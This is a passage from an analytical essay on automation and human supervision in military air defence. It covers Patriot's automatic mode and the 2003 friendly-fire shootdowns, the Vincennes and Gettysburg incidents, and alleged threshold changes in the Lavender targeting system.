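Crews may also come to treat weak evidence as sufficient. In the raid, even a track the classifier has not flagged is about 4.9% likely to be hostile, compared with 0.05% on the ordinary day. A crew that expects a raid and considers a miss nineteen times as bad as a wrong shot would be close to firing at unflagged tracks. Knowing the correct base rate does not protect friendly aircraft if the threshold is low enough. At a threshold of 0.20, a crew that knows it is an ordinary day will still fire at every flagged track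 and hit two friendly aircraft for each hostile one.

A program can contain the same mistake implicitly. Engineers who want to catch every missile in a heavy attack will write broad criteria, and the resulting false alarms matter less when most tracks are hostile. If a unit then uses those criteria when most tracks are friendly, it acts as though it were under heavy attack. Similarly, a machine learning classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and friendly examples will usually produce threat scores that are too high where hostile tracks are rare, unless someone corrects them for the local base rate.

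Real base rates can be much lower than 1 in 100. Over 30 days in 2003, US and allied Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If the imaginary classifier had judged each flight once, it would have flagged about 820 friendly flights and eight or nine missiles, so only about 1% of its flags would have been correct. The actual system did far better, shooting down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) calculates that those two made up 18% of the eleven engagements by US units. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, led the Army's study of why the shootdowns happened.

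### Warning time and saturation

The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile until it is close. If a ship's radar first detects one at 30 kilometres and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, it will reach the ship in 100 seconds. Suppose the radar and software take 10 seconds to form a steady track, an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach the missile, the crew needs 10 seconds to see whether it hit, and a second interceptor takes another 20. That leaves the crew 40 seconds for judgement. A missile three times as fast would arrive in 33 seconds. The crew would have to give up the second shot and would still have only about three seconds to think.

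An operator with 40 seconds may have enough time to judge one track, and can judge four by spending 10 seconds on each. With eight missiles in the air, the operator has five seconds for each, and with twenty, only two. Crews facing a saturation attack can judge tracks in groups, which lowers the threshold for firing because in practice they fire at everything that comes from a certain direction. Alternatively, they can switch to an automatic mode, which transfers the authority to fire from the crew to the system.

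Automatic fire is a reasonable choice while the attack lasts. Most tracks are hostile, so the system is usually right when it flags one as a threat, and any threat it misses may be disastrous. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, doubts that people supervise such weapons well, but accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles calls for a high level of automation, because operators approving each shot could be overwhelmed. Boulanin and Verbruggen likewise found that militaries intend their defensive systems to fire autonomously only when people have too little time to respond.

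After a raid, the base rate of threats can drop to that of an ordinary day within minutes, but the system stays in automatic mode until someone changes it. The end of a raid is also less clear than its beginning, which the first missile marks. An officer who switches back to manual will have to answer for the next missile that gets through, while leaving the system in automatic mode does not look like a decision. The record is skewed too, because interceptions are widely known, but a near engagement of a friendly aircraft may go unreported. Over years, an army can also come to depend on automatic mode. It trains crews less because the machine does the work, which leaves them less able to operate without it.

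### Patriot's automatic mode before 2003

The history of the Patriot air defence system shows most of this. Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Each battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In 2003, the software that classified targets used fixed rules, not machine learning.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. No airliners or friendly fighters flew that high, and in a nuclear war almost any risk of a wrong shot would have been acceptable. In the formula's terms, Safeguard had a very high L_miss and an L_false close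 to zero. Patriot inherited the logic but worked in lower and far more crowded airspace. Its automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement without stopping it.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave the system a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to control each step, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, but no disaster followed, and the Army was very pleased with the system. It then relied on automatic operation while cutting the experience and training of its crews. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

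Switching to automatic mode against Scuds was an authorised and justified expansion. The changes over the following years are harder to classify. Hawley describes reliance on the automatic mode as the Army's choice, but in his 2007 report he also writes that developers and users "edged into" the situation of 2003, as each upgrade moved a little more of the work from the operator to the software. That is drift, even if someone approved every upgrade. No one seems to have considered the combined effect of the upgrades and decided that a Cold War missile defence mode should operate while thousands of friendly flights passed overhead.

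Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully correct this in later versions, and the warnings did not reach the people who trained the crews. The crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

### The Tornado

The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's role in 2003 as defence against ballistic missiles, with permission to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. Patriot had no general air-defence task. Both shootdowns began when an aircraft was mistaken for a missile, so the formal limit on targets did not protect aircraft.

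Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just started its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry.

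The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The track now met every criterion for a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, and US Central Command agreed, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

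The board found several causes, and the classification criteria are the most relevant to thresholds. The engineers had based them on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile that exist around the world, so they were broad enough to include a Tornado descending towards its base. The board thought that they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. This is a real example of the base-rate mistake, because the criteria did not account for the fact that almost everything in the air belonged to the coalition.

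Missing information made the error harder to catch. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that may not have triggered a cockpit warning. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but a crew that thought its equipment was working would have had no reason to use it. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 query, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a complete power failure in the Tornado would presumably have prevented a Mode 1 reply too.

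The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, and the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this isolation from headquarters "autonomous" operation, a term that does not refer here to the automatic mode. By the Ministry's account, the crew launched the missile. With a wider view of the air traffic, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

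The board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned not to wait, and a crew that believes a missile is a minute away has strong reason to act before it arrives.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was a sensible way to give people a second look at each target. But if a battery was in automatic mode, "ready" now meant that the launcher would fire at the next target that met the criteria.

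*Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) recounts that two days after the Tornado incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired a missile at it, but nobody died.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (CBS News, *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*). According to Hawley, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, a newer type with its own radar seeker, found no missile and homed in on White's aircraft.

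Official and later accounts differ on where the false track came from. According to Central Command's summary, as described in a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and the battalion's coordination centre then labelled the jet's path as a missile track. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The two accounts may overlap. Ding explains that nearby Patriot radars tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If so, the jet caused the track, even though the track did not show the jet's position.

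The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was unfair because the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush, and he had done what the Army trained him to do.

Taken alone, the shots in both cases were misidentifications, because the rules permitted attacks on missiles and there was no missile. The scope had already widened through the broad criteria and the habit of leaving the automatic mode on. It was then deliberately narrowed in the F/A-18 case, but a single ambiguous order reversed that.

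Patriot also did the job the Army had sent it to do, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, with no damage or deaths from the attacks, and judged the overall missile defence "a substantial success". Any case for keeping the batteries in semi-automatic mode has to include an estimate of how many of those nine missiles they would have intercepted in that mode.

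### What the militaries changed

After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so in Hawley's view the decision removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested in an attack.

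The Defense Science Board recommended the less drastic step of giving operators more control over engagements. It observed that the batteries had operated largely automatically, which would suit heavy missile attacks but not a war with nine missiles. It also called for repairs to Mode 4 identification, better links between air-defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

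The Army replaced the standby improvisation with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, the launchers stay ready, but operators must consent to each engagement. This separates a launcher's readiness from permission to fire, which standby had conflated. On the British side, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

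Ding and Hawley disagree about how much a better crew could have done. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they would have had very little time or information to help them overrule the software. He mainly blames a development process that brought in operators only when the design was almost finished. Hawley also traces the failures to decisions made years earlier, but he considers expertise essential, because a supervised system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is inadequately trained. The Tornado inquiry gives some support to Hawley, because a crew trained to expect false alarms might have waited for the flight path to change. The F/A-18 case fits Ding's argument better, because an operator cannot easily recognize a ghost track as false, and the design of the controls turned an order to prepare into an order to fire.

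The changes have only partly lasted. Hawley reported that by 2017 crews were learning that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, but the Army had not lengthened their training much. In operational tests, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when the test departed from its script.

Friendly fire in air defence continued after Patriot's reforms. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea and hit one, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). On 1 March 2026 friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that early accounts blamed either a Kuwaiti Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter. Neither government had explained the cause when the article appeared four days after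 the incident. Those accounts do not establish that an automatic mode played any part.

### A comparison from targeting: Lavender

The clearest public allegation that a military loosened a machine-learning threshold in wartime concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. According to published accounts, it helped intelligence officers choose people to attack. Lavender is not a defensive system and does not detect incoming fire or launch anything, but what those officers said about its settings is relevant here.

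In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the claims of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved wide use of the list a couple of weeks into the war, after a sample check found that about 90% of the people marked were linked to such groups. The number of names depended on the threshold officers set, which the sources said changed. They said officers also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative at times, which led the system to mark police officers and civil defence workers. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man.

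The Israeli army denied this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. No outside body has been able to inspect the system, so the claims about its settings remain allegations.

If the officers' account is right, the 90% figure was less reassuring than it seemed, because it applied only to people above a certain score at a certain time. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the share of correct names should fall, and the earlier check cannot show by how much. A Patriot battery faces the same problem when it reuses criteria that worked in an earlier war.

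The crew that fired on the Tornado hurried because they believed a missile would reach them in about a minute. The officers who described Lavender mentioned no such deadline, but said their superiors kept demanding more targets.

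## Human supervision under time pressure

People often defend automatic weapons by saying that a person is watching and can stop them. To keep a weapon within its scope, that person must notice that it is about to engage an object, understand what the object is and why the system selected it, decide whether the orders allow the shot, and intervene in time.

### The supervisor's tasks

Heavy workload makes it harder to notice a problem. A warship's crew fights from a combat information centre, a room full of consoles and voice circuits, where an officer absorbed in one fight may not see another begin. Quiet periods also make problems harder to notice, because a tired person who has watched an empty screen for hours checks it less often.

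Expectation harms a supervisor's understanding of the situation more than any other factor. A crew that has been warned of an attack will tend to read an ambiguous track as the attack. If the display shows only a symbol marked "hostile", the supervisor can accept or reject the system's judgement but can't check it.

Short warning times make the decision to fire harder, because a supervisor who waits for better information may miss the last chance to fire effectively. People in a hurry also rely on what colleagues tell them instead of reading the data themselves.

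To intervene, the supervisor needs a control that works as he or she expects. In 2003 a Patriot officer ordered launchers to "ready" and did not expect them to fire by themselves. Communications also have to work, because the person who knows a shot is wrong may be a pilot on another radio circuit.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a crew to fire on a false alarm or overlook a threat the machine missed. Some deference to the machine is still sensible, as the imaginary classifier from the discussion of thresholds illustrates. It flagged 95 hostile tracks and 198 friendly ones on an ordinary day, and 4,750 hostile tracks and 100 friendly ones during a raid. Suppose a supervisor correctly stops the weapon for 90% of the flagged friendly tracks, but also stops it for 5% of the hostile ones. On the ordinary day, the supervisor protects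 about 178 friendly aircraft and lets about five attackers through. During the raid, the supervisor protects 90 friendly aircraft and lets about 240 attackers through. A commander who has just survived the raid has good reason to tell supervisors to stop interfering, but that advice will be wrong once the raid ends and most flagged tracks are friendly again.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar, computers, displays and missiles. It tracked aircraft using conventional automation, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft they were. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key himself. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*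 (1988) contains the findings of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, and comments by two senior officers who disagreed about which errors mattered.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served airliners. Recent experience also gave the crew reason to think that an aircraft they had to challenge would probably be military. Between 2 June and 2 July, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. In 125 cases the aircraft belonged to Iran's military, and in only two was it an airliner, although at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic centre in a single week that July.

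At about 06:15 GMT, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats at 06:43. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, on a course towards the ships.

The Vincennes detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Another operator queried its transponder, which was sending a code in Mode III, a mode that civil and military aircraft both use. But the operator's separate indicator also briefly showed a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The indicator did not follow a moving target automatically, and the operator had left its range setting on the airport at Bandar Abbas. The Mode II code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because the atmosphere was carrying signals unusually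 far that day.

A crewman interpreted a stray signal as a possible F-14 and announced it. A colleague then labeled the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens, which made the tentative identification look like an established fact.

The Vincennes sent repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, and nobody answered. Fogarty found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers told his superior, on another ship, that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superior agreed on the condition that the Vincennes warn the aircraft first, but had no time to verify the identification.

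At 20 miles Rogers held his fire because the aircraft was giving off none of the radar signals he expected from a fighter. He was still directing the fight with the boats. One of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment around the room. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the commanders, began to report that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. By the end he was shouting, but the data tapes show that the airliner was climbing the whole time.

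| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, associated with F-14s |
| Altitude | 12,950 feet at launch, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a corridor 20 miles wide, just over 3 miles from its centre line | Off the centre line, which airliners usually followed |

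Rogers fired two missiles when the aircraft was about 10 miles away. They hit it at 13,500 feet, roughly seven minutes after the Vincennes first detected it. More than nine hours later, the ship was still reporting the wrong altitude, speed and transponder code.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew members thought it was a pilgrim flight, and an observer described people shouting that it was a commercial aircraft. The captain judged that it was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere, but none of this changed the decision aboard the Vincennes.

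### The dispute over the cause

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, but might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who joined the inquiry suggested that "scenario fulfillment" could explain the false altitude reports. The coordinator was certain he was watching an F-14 on its way to attack, so his mind may have rejected data that didn't fit. They also pointed to fatigue and the stress of combat.

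General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, gave more weight to the role of the officer who advised Rogers on air defence. The officer passed on reports that the aircraft was descending as fact, although the console in front of him showed it climbing. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Crist thought the officer's last report might have been pivotal and issued him a letter of censure.

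Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any of these errors had decided the outcome. He argued that an attacker could send a civilian code or none, and could attack from 13,000 feet as well as from 7,000. Without the F-14 label, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe mainly blamed Iran, for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. He recommended withdrawing the censure, and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

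Crowe was defending the captain, but his argument raises a larger concern about scope. If correct data would not have saved Flight 655, the crew was in practice prepared to fire at almost any silent aircraft that left Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship during a sea battle, and a scheduled flight to Dubai could meet that description. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight, which means the crew needed proof that it was harmless.

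Rogers misidentified his target, believing it was a fighter. But he fired after an authorised change in which the Navy, following the Stark attack, put new emphasis on captains' authority to fire first. The "assumed enemy" label widened the grounds for firing further, at least in practice, because the lack of an identification then counted as a reason for suspicion.

In 1988 the blame fell largely on the Vincennes crew, as the headline of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* suggests. The equipment also contributed. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to read it from a small display at a console. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The system also changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 during the approach. At 06:52 an operator briefly called up the old number, which by then belonged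 to an aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew reported, though this may be a coincidence. *Machine Failing* counts the Vincennes among the accidents that better software development might have prevented.

The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted Fogarty's findings with Crowe's earlier statements that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor. According to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*, Iran's government maintains that the United States recklessly shot down the aircraft after provoking Iranian forces, and some analysts blame Rogers for being too aggressive.

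Automation bias is a poor description of what went wrong. The computers had the right altitude, and the officers trusted their colleagues instead.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, had almost the opposite problem, because its crew trusted identification equipment that was not working. In December 2024 the ship was in charge of air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group in the Red Sea. The group had just launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. The ships and aircraft shot down two anti-ship missiles and two drones, according to an American official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

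About six hours after the strikes began, the Gettysburg fired two missiles in quick succession at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. *Five minutes of chaos* reconstructed the events from the 152-page investigation the Navy released in December 2025. The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Its two aviators saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected before it struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another Super Hornet and fell into the sea. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

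Several sources of information had failed at once. The ship's friend-or-foe (IFF) equipment had been breaking down intermittently, sometimes showing old signals or failing to match a signal to its track. The sailors on watch did not know it wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had faults.

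People on the ship believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and investigators partly blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This is closer to automation bias than the Vincennes case is, because the crew treated the absence of a friendly signal as meaningful when the equipment could not reliably show one.

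Someone on a radio circuit called, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute of each other, so even a quick order could have prevented only the second shot.

The crew had also had little practice with the rest of the group. The Gettysburg had operated with it for only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. One official complained that their joint training had left no chance to correct problems and try again. In its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames too little integrated training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning colleagues who challenge a mistake. Fatigue probably made such challenges harder,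 since crews across the group often worked on limited sleep, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

The investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither responsible nor prudent". They accepted that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. But they judged him by all the information available to him, and held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and training. Fogarty had applied a gentler standard, judging Rogers mainly by what his crew told him. The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain in January 2025, and the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he too had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk.

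Officials said that the IFF problem also affected other ships and came partly from software. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that officials also insisted the shootdown was preventable despite the pressure of combat.

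The Gettysburg case also counts as a misidentification, since no published finding shows that anyone had widened the ship's rules or settings. But tolerating the IFF faults for weeks had much the same effect as loosening the criteria for firing, because friendly pilots could no longer rely on the signal to protect them.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait, 2026

Much less is known about the three American F-15E fighters shot down by friendly fire over Kuwait on the night of 1 March 2026, US time. In the first official account, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Many readers took "air defenses" to mean missiles fired from the ground.

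Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the American jets. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) repeated the report and cited a source who said Kuwaiti forces were on edge. Shortly before, an Iranian drone had got through Kuwait's defences and killed six American troops at a port. Central Command would not say whether a Kuwaiti aircraft was involved. The Journal relied on three people familiar with the investigation's first findings, and Reuters could not independently confirm the story, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*.

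Later reports have confirmed that the loss was friendly fire, but not why it happened. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still attributed it to Kuwaiti friendly fire. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service had listed all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. Neither government appears to have published a finding on the cause.

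On present evidence, a person misidentified the target in this case, and there is no public evidence that AI played any part. If the Journal's sources are right, a trained pilot decided to fire, which is what people usually mean when they ask for a human in the loop. But the public record does not show what his radar displayed, what the controllers told him or whether his orders had changed after the drone strike. If commanders had loosened his orders, the incident would involve a widening of scope as well as a mistake.

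### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can in principle show how often crews resist bad advice, which investigations can't do because they begin with a disaster. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. Participants received advice from a human or an AI, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less competent.

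People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and the described competence of the adviser. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them more likely to accept a machine's errors than no course at all.

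The published experiments give no reliable estimate of how often trained operators would accept a false alarm in combat. The survey participants were members of the public who were not under fire. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gets somewhat closer to military users by comparing US Military Academy cadets with the general public, but cadets also differ from an air-defence crew in its fourth week of night watches. The paper describes behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as almost absent.

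### Patriot and Aegis crews

The US Army and Navy have used broadly similar air-defence automation in different ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. It concludes that organisations can employ the same technology differently through their doctrine, training, procedures and certification, and that each of these can build in automation bias.

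Before 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system's classifications and act on them quickly. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification from the software. On an Aegis ship, by contrast, identification was officially a human task. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew of the Vincennes ignored correct altitude data and believed a wrong report from a person.

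The lesson of CSET's study is that an organisation can reduce automation bias, but accidents remain possible, as the Gettysburg shootdown showed a month after the study appeared. This evidence doesn't establish which approach is safer. A fair comparison would count correct decisions as well as famous mistakes, and would allow for the different threats the two systems face, since ballistic missiles leave people far less time than most aircraft do.

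The comparison weakens the case for always trusting the machine to the same degree. An order to rely on the Aegis data might have saved Flight 655, but the same order could have made things worse on the Gettysburg, where some data were missing or out of date. Operators need to know which parts of the system are working at that moment, and nobody had told the operators on the Gettysburg.

### Whether a person in the loop prevents widening

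There is good evidence that people supervising weapons under time pressure can hold fire. The day before the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, USS Halsey warned away a potentially threatening F-14. Fogarty recorded 150 challenges in the preceding month, with no other shootdown among them. Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, had said he would fire at 20 miles, but he let Flight 655 come closer because one piece of evidence was missing. A system set to fire automatically at that distance and heading would not have waited for the evidence.

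Requiring a person's approval also keeps the authority to fire from passing to the machine. Only one of the Vincennes's two Phalanx guns was working that day. It was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, so it could track a target but not shoot at it. This simple control kept the authority to fire with the crew while they were busy elsewhere.

Human supervision does not stop scope from widening in the other dimensions, because people can approve a wider set of targets as easily as a machine can be set to accept them. Aboard the Vincennes, the crew had labeled the airliner "assumed enemy" and were already treating it as one before Rogers considered it. A second approver did not help much either, because Rogers's superior authorized the engagement without any independent information about the aircraft.

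Better AI could make human supervision harder. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that systems which reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over judgements they should make themselves. That is plausible for defensive weapons, since a classifier that is nearly always right gives its supervisor little practice in catching errors. But the same software could also check human reports against the sensor data. An alert that the aircraft was climbing might have helped the Vincennes's air-defence officer when the coordinator was shouting that it was diving.

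*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts most of the responsibility on designers, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system. The altitude display on the Vincennes supports this, because the crew could not have put that information on the large screens. The Gettysburg case supports it only partly. The crew could not rewrite the faulty software, but commanders could have given the ship more time with the carrier's aircraft and made sure the watch team knew IFF was failing.

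## Using defensive weapons against new kinds of target

A crew can supervise a weapon carefully and still use it against something its designers never had in mind. In the Second World War, the German army used its 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun to destroy tanks. Modern defensive weapons come to be used against new kinds of target in much the same way. This can happen when engineers upgrade the weapon, an army runs short of something better, a commander moves the weapon closer to the enemy, or a unit uses the weapon's aiming equipment for another job.

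A weapon's sensor, guidance and warhead limit which targets it can hit and destroy. A radar that finds missiles by their speed may lose a slow boat among the reflections from waves. A missile that homes on a radar echo needs a target that stands out from its surroundings, such as an aircraft against the sky rather than a building among other buildings. The warhead of an anti-aircraft missile is usually too small to break a bunker, but it can easily wreck a house. These limits often make a new use inaccurate without making it impossible, so software settings and orders have to prevent the shots that the hardware allows.

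### Phalanx against boats

The original Phalanx was poorly suited to small boats. A speedboat doing 40 knots covers about 20 metres a second, a fifteenth of the speed of a typical anti-ship missile, and a fishing boat may go as fast as an attacking one. Block 1B, which the U.S. Navy first installed on the frigate USS Underwood in 1999, added an infrared camera. *Navy Overhauls Phalanx Ship Defense Weapon* (2013) also lists a video tracker, better barrels and new ammunition, and puts the average cost of converting an older gun at about $4.5 million.

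The U.S. Navy widened the list of targets but kept tighter control over the new ones. According to an archived Navy fact file, the gun automatically engages missiles and aircraft, while a "man-in-the-loop system" deals with boats, helicopters, small aircraft and surface mines. The gun also fires more slowly at these targets, at 3,000 rounds a minute instead of 4,500, so a full magazine lasts 31 seconds instead of 21.

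The operator can examine a speedboat on camera, but the picture doesn't show why it is approaching. Firing could also do more harm, because a boat, unlike a missile, has a crew. The video tracker automatically follows an object once it has locked on. The Navy's descriptions don't mention machine learning, and a person decides whether to shoot at a boat.

### SM-6 against ships

The Standard Missile-6, or SM-6, is a ship-launched missile for shooting down aircraft and cruise missiles. In February 2016 the US Secretary of Defense, Ash Carter, announced that the Navy was modifying it to hit enemy ships as well. USNI News' *SecDef Carter Confirms Navy Developing Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile for Cruisers, Destroyers* (2016) put its range against ships at more than 200 nautical miles and its top speed at Mach 3.5. The manufacturer, Raytheon, would say only that the main change was the addition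 of GPS.

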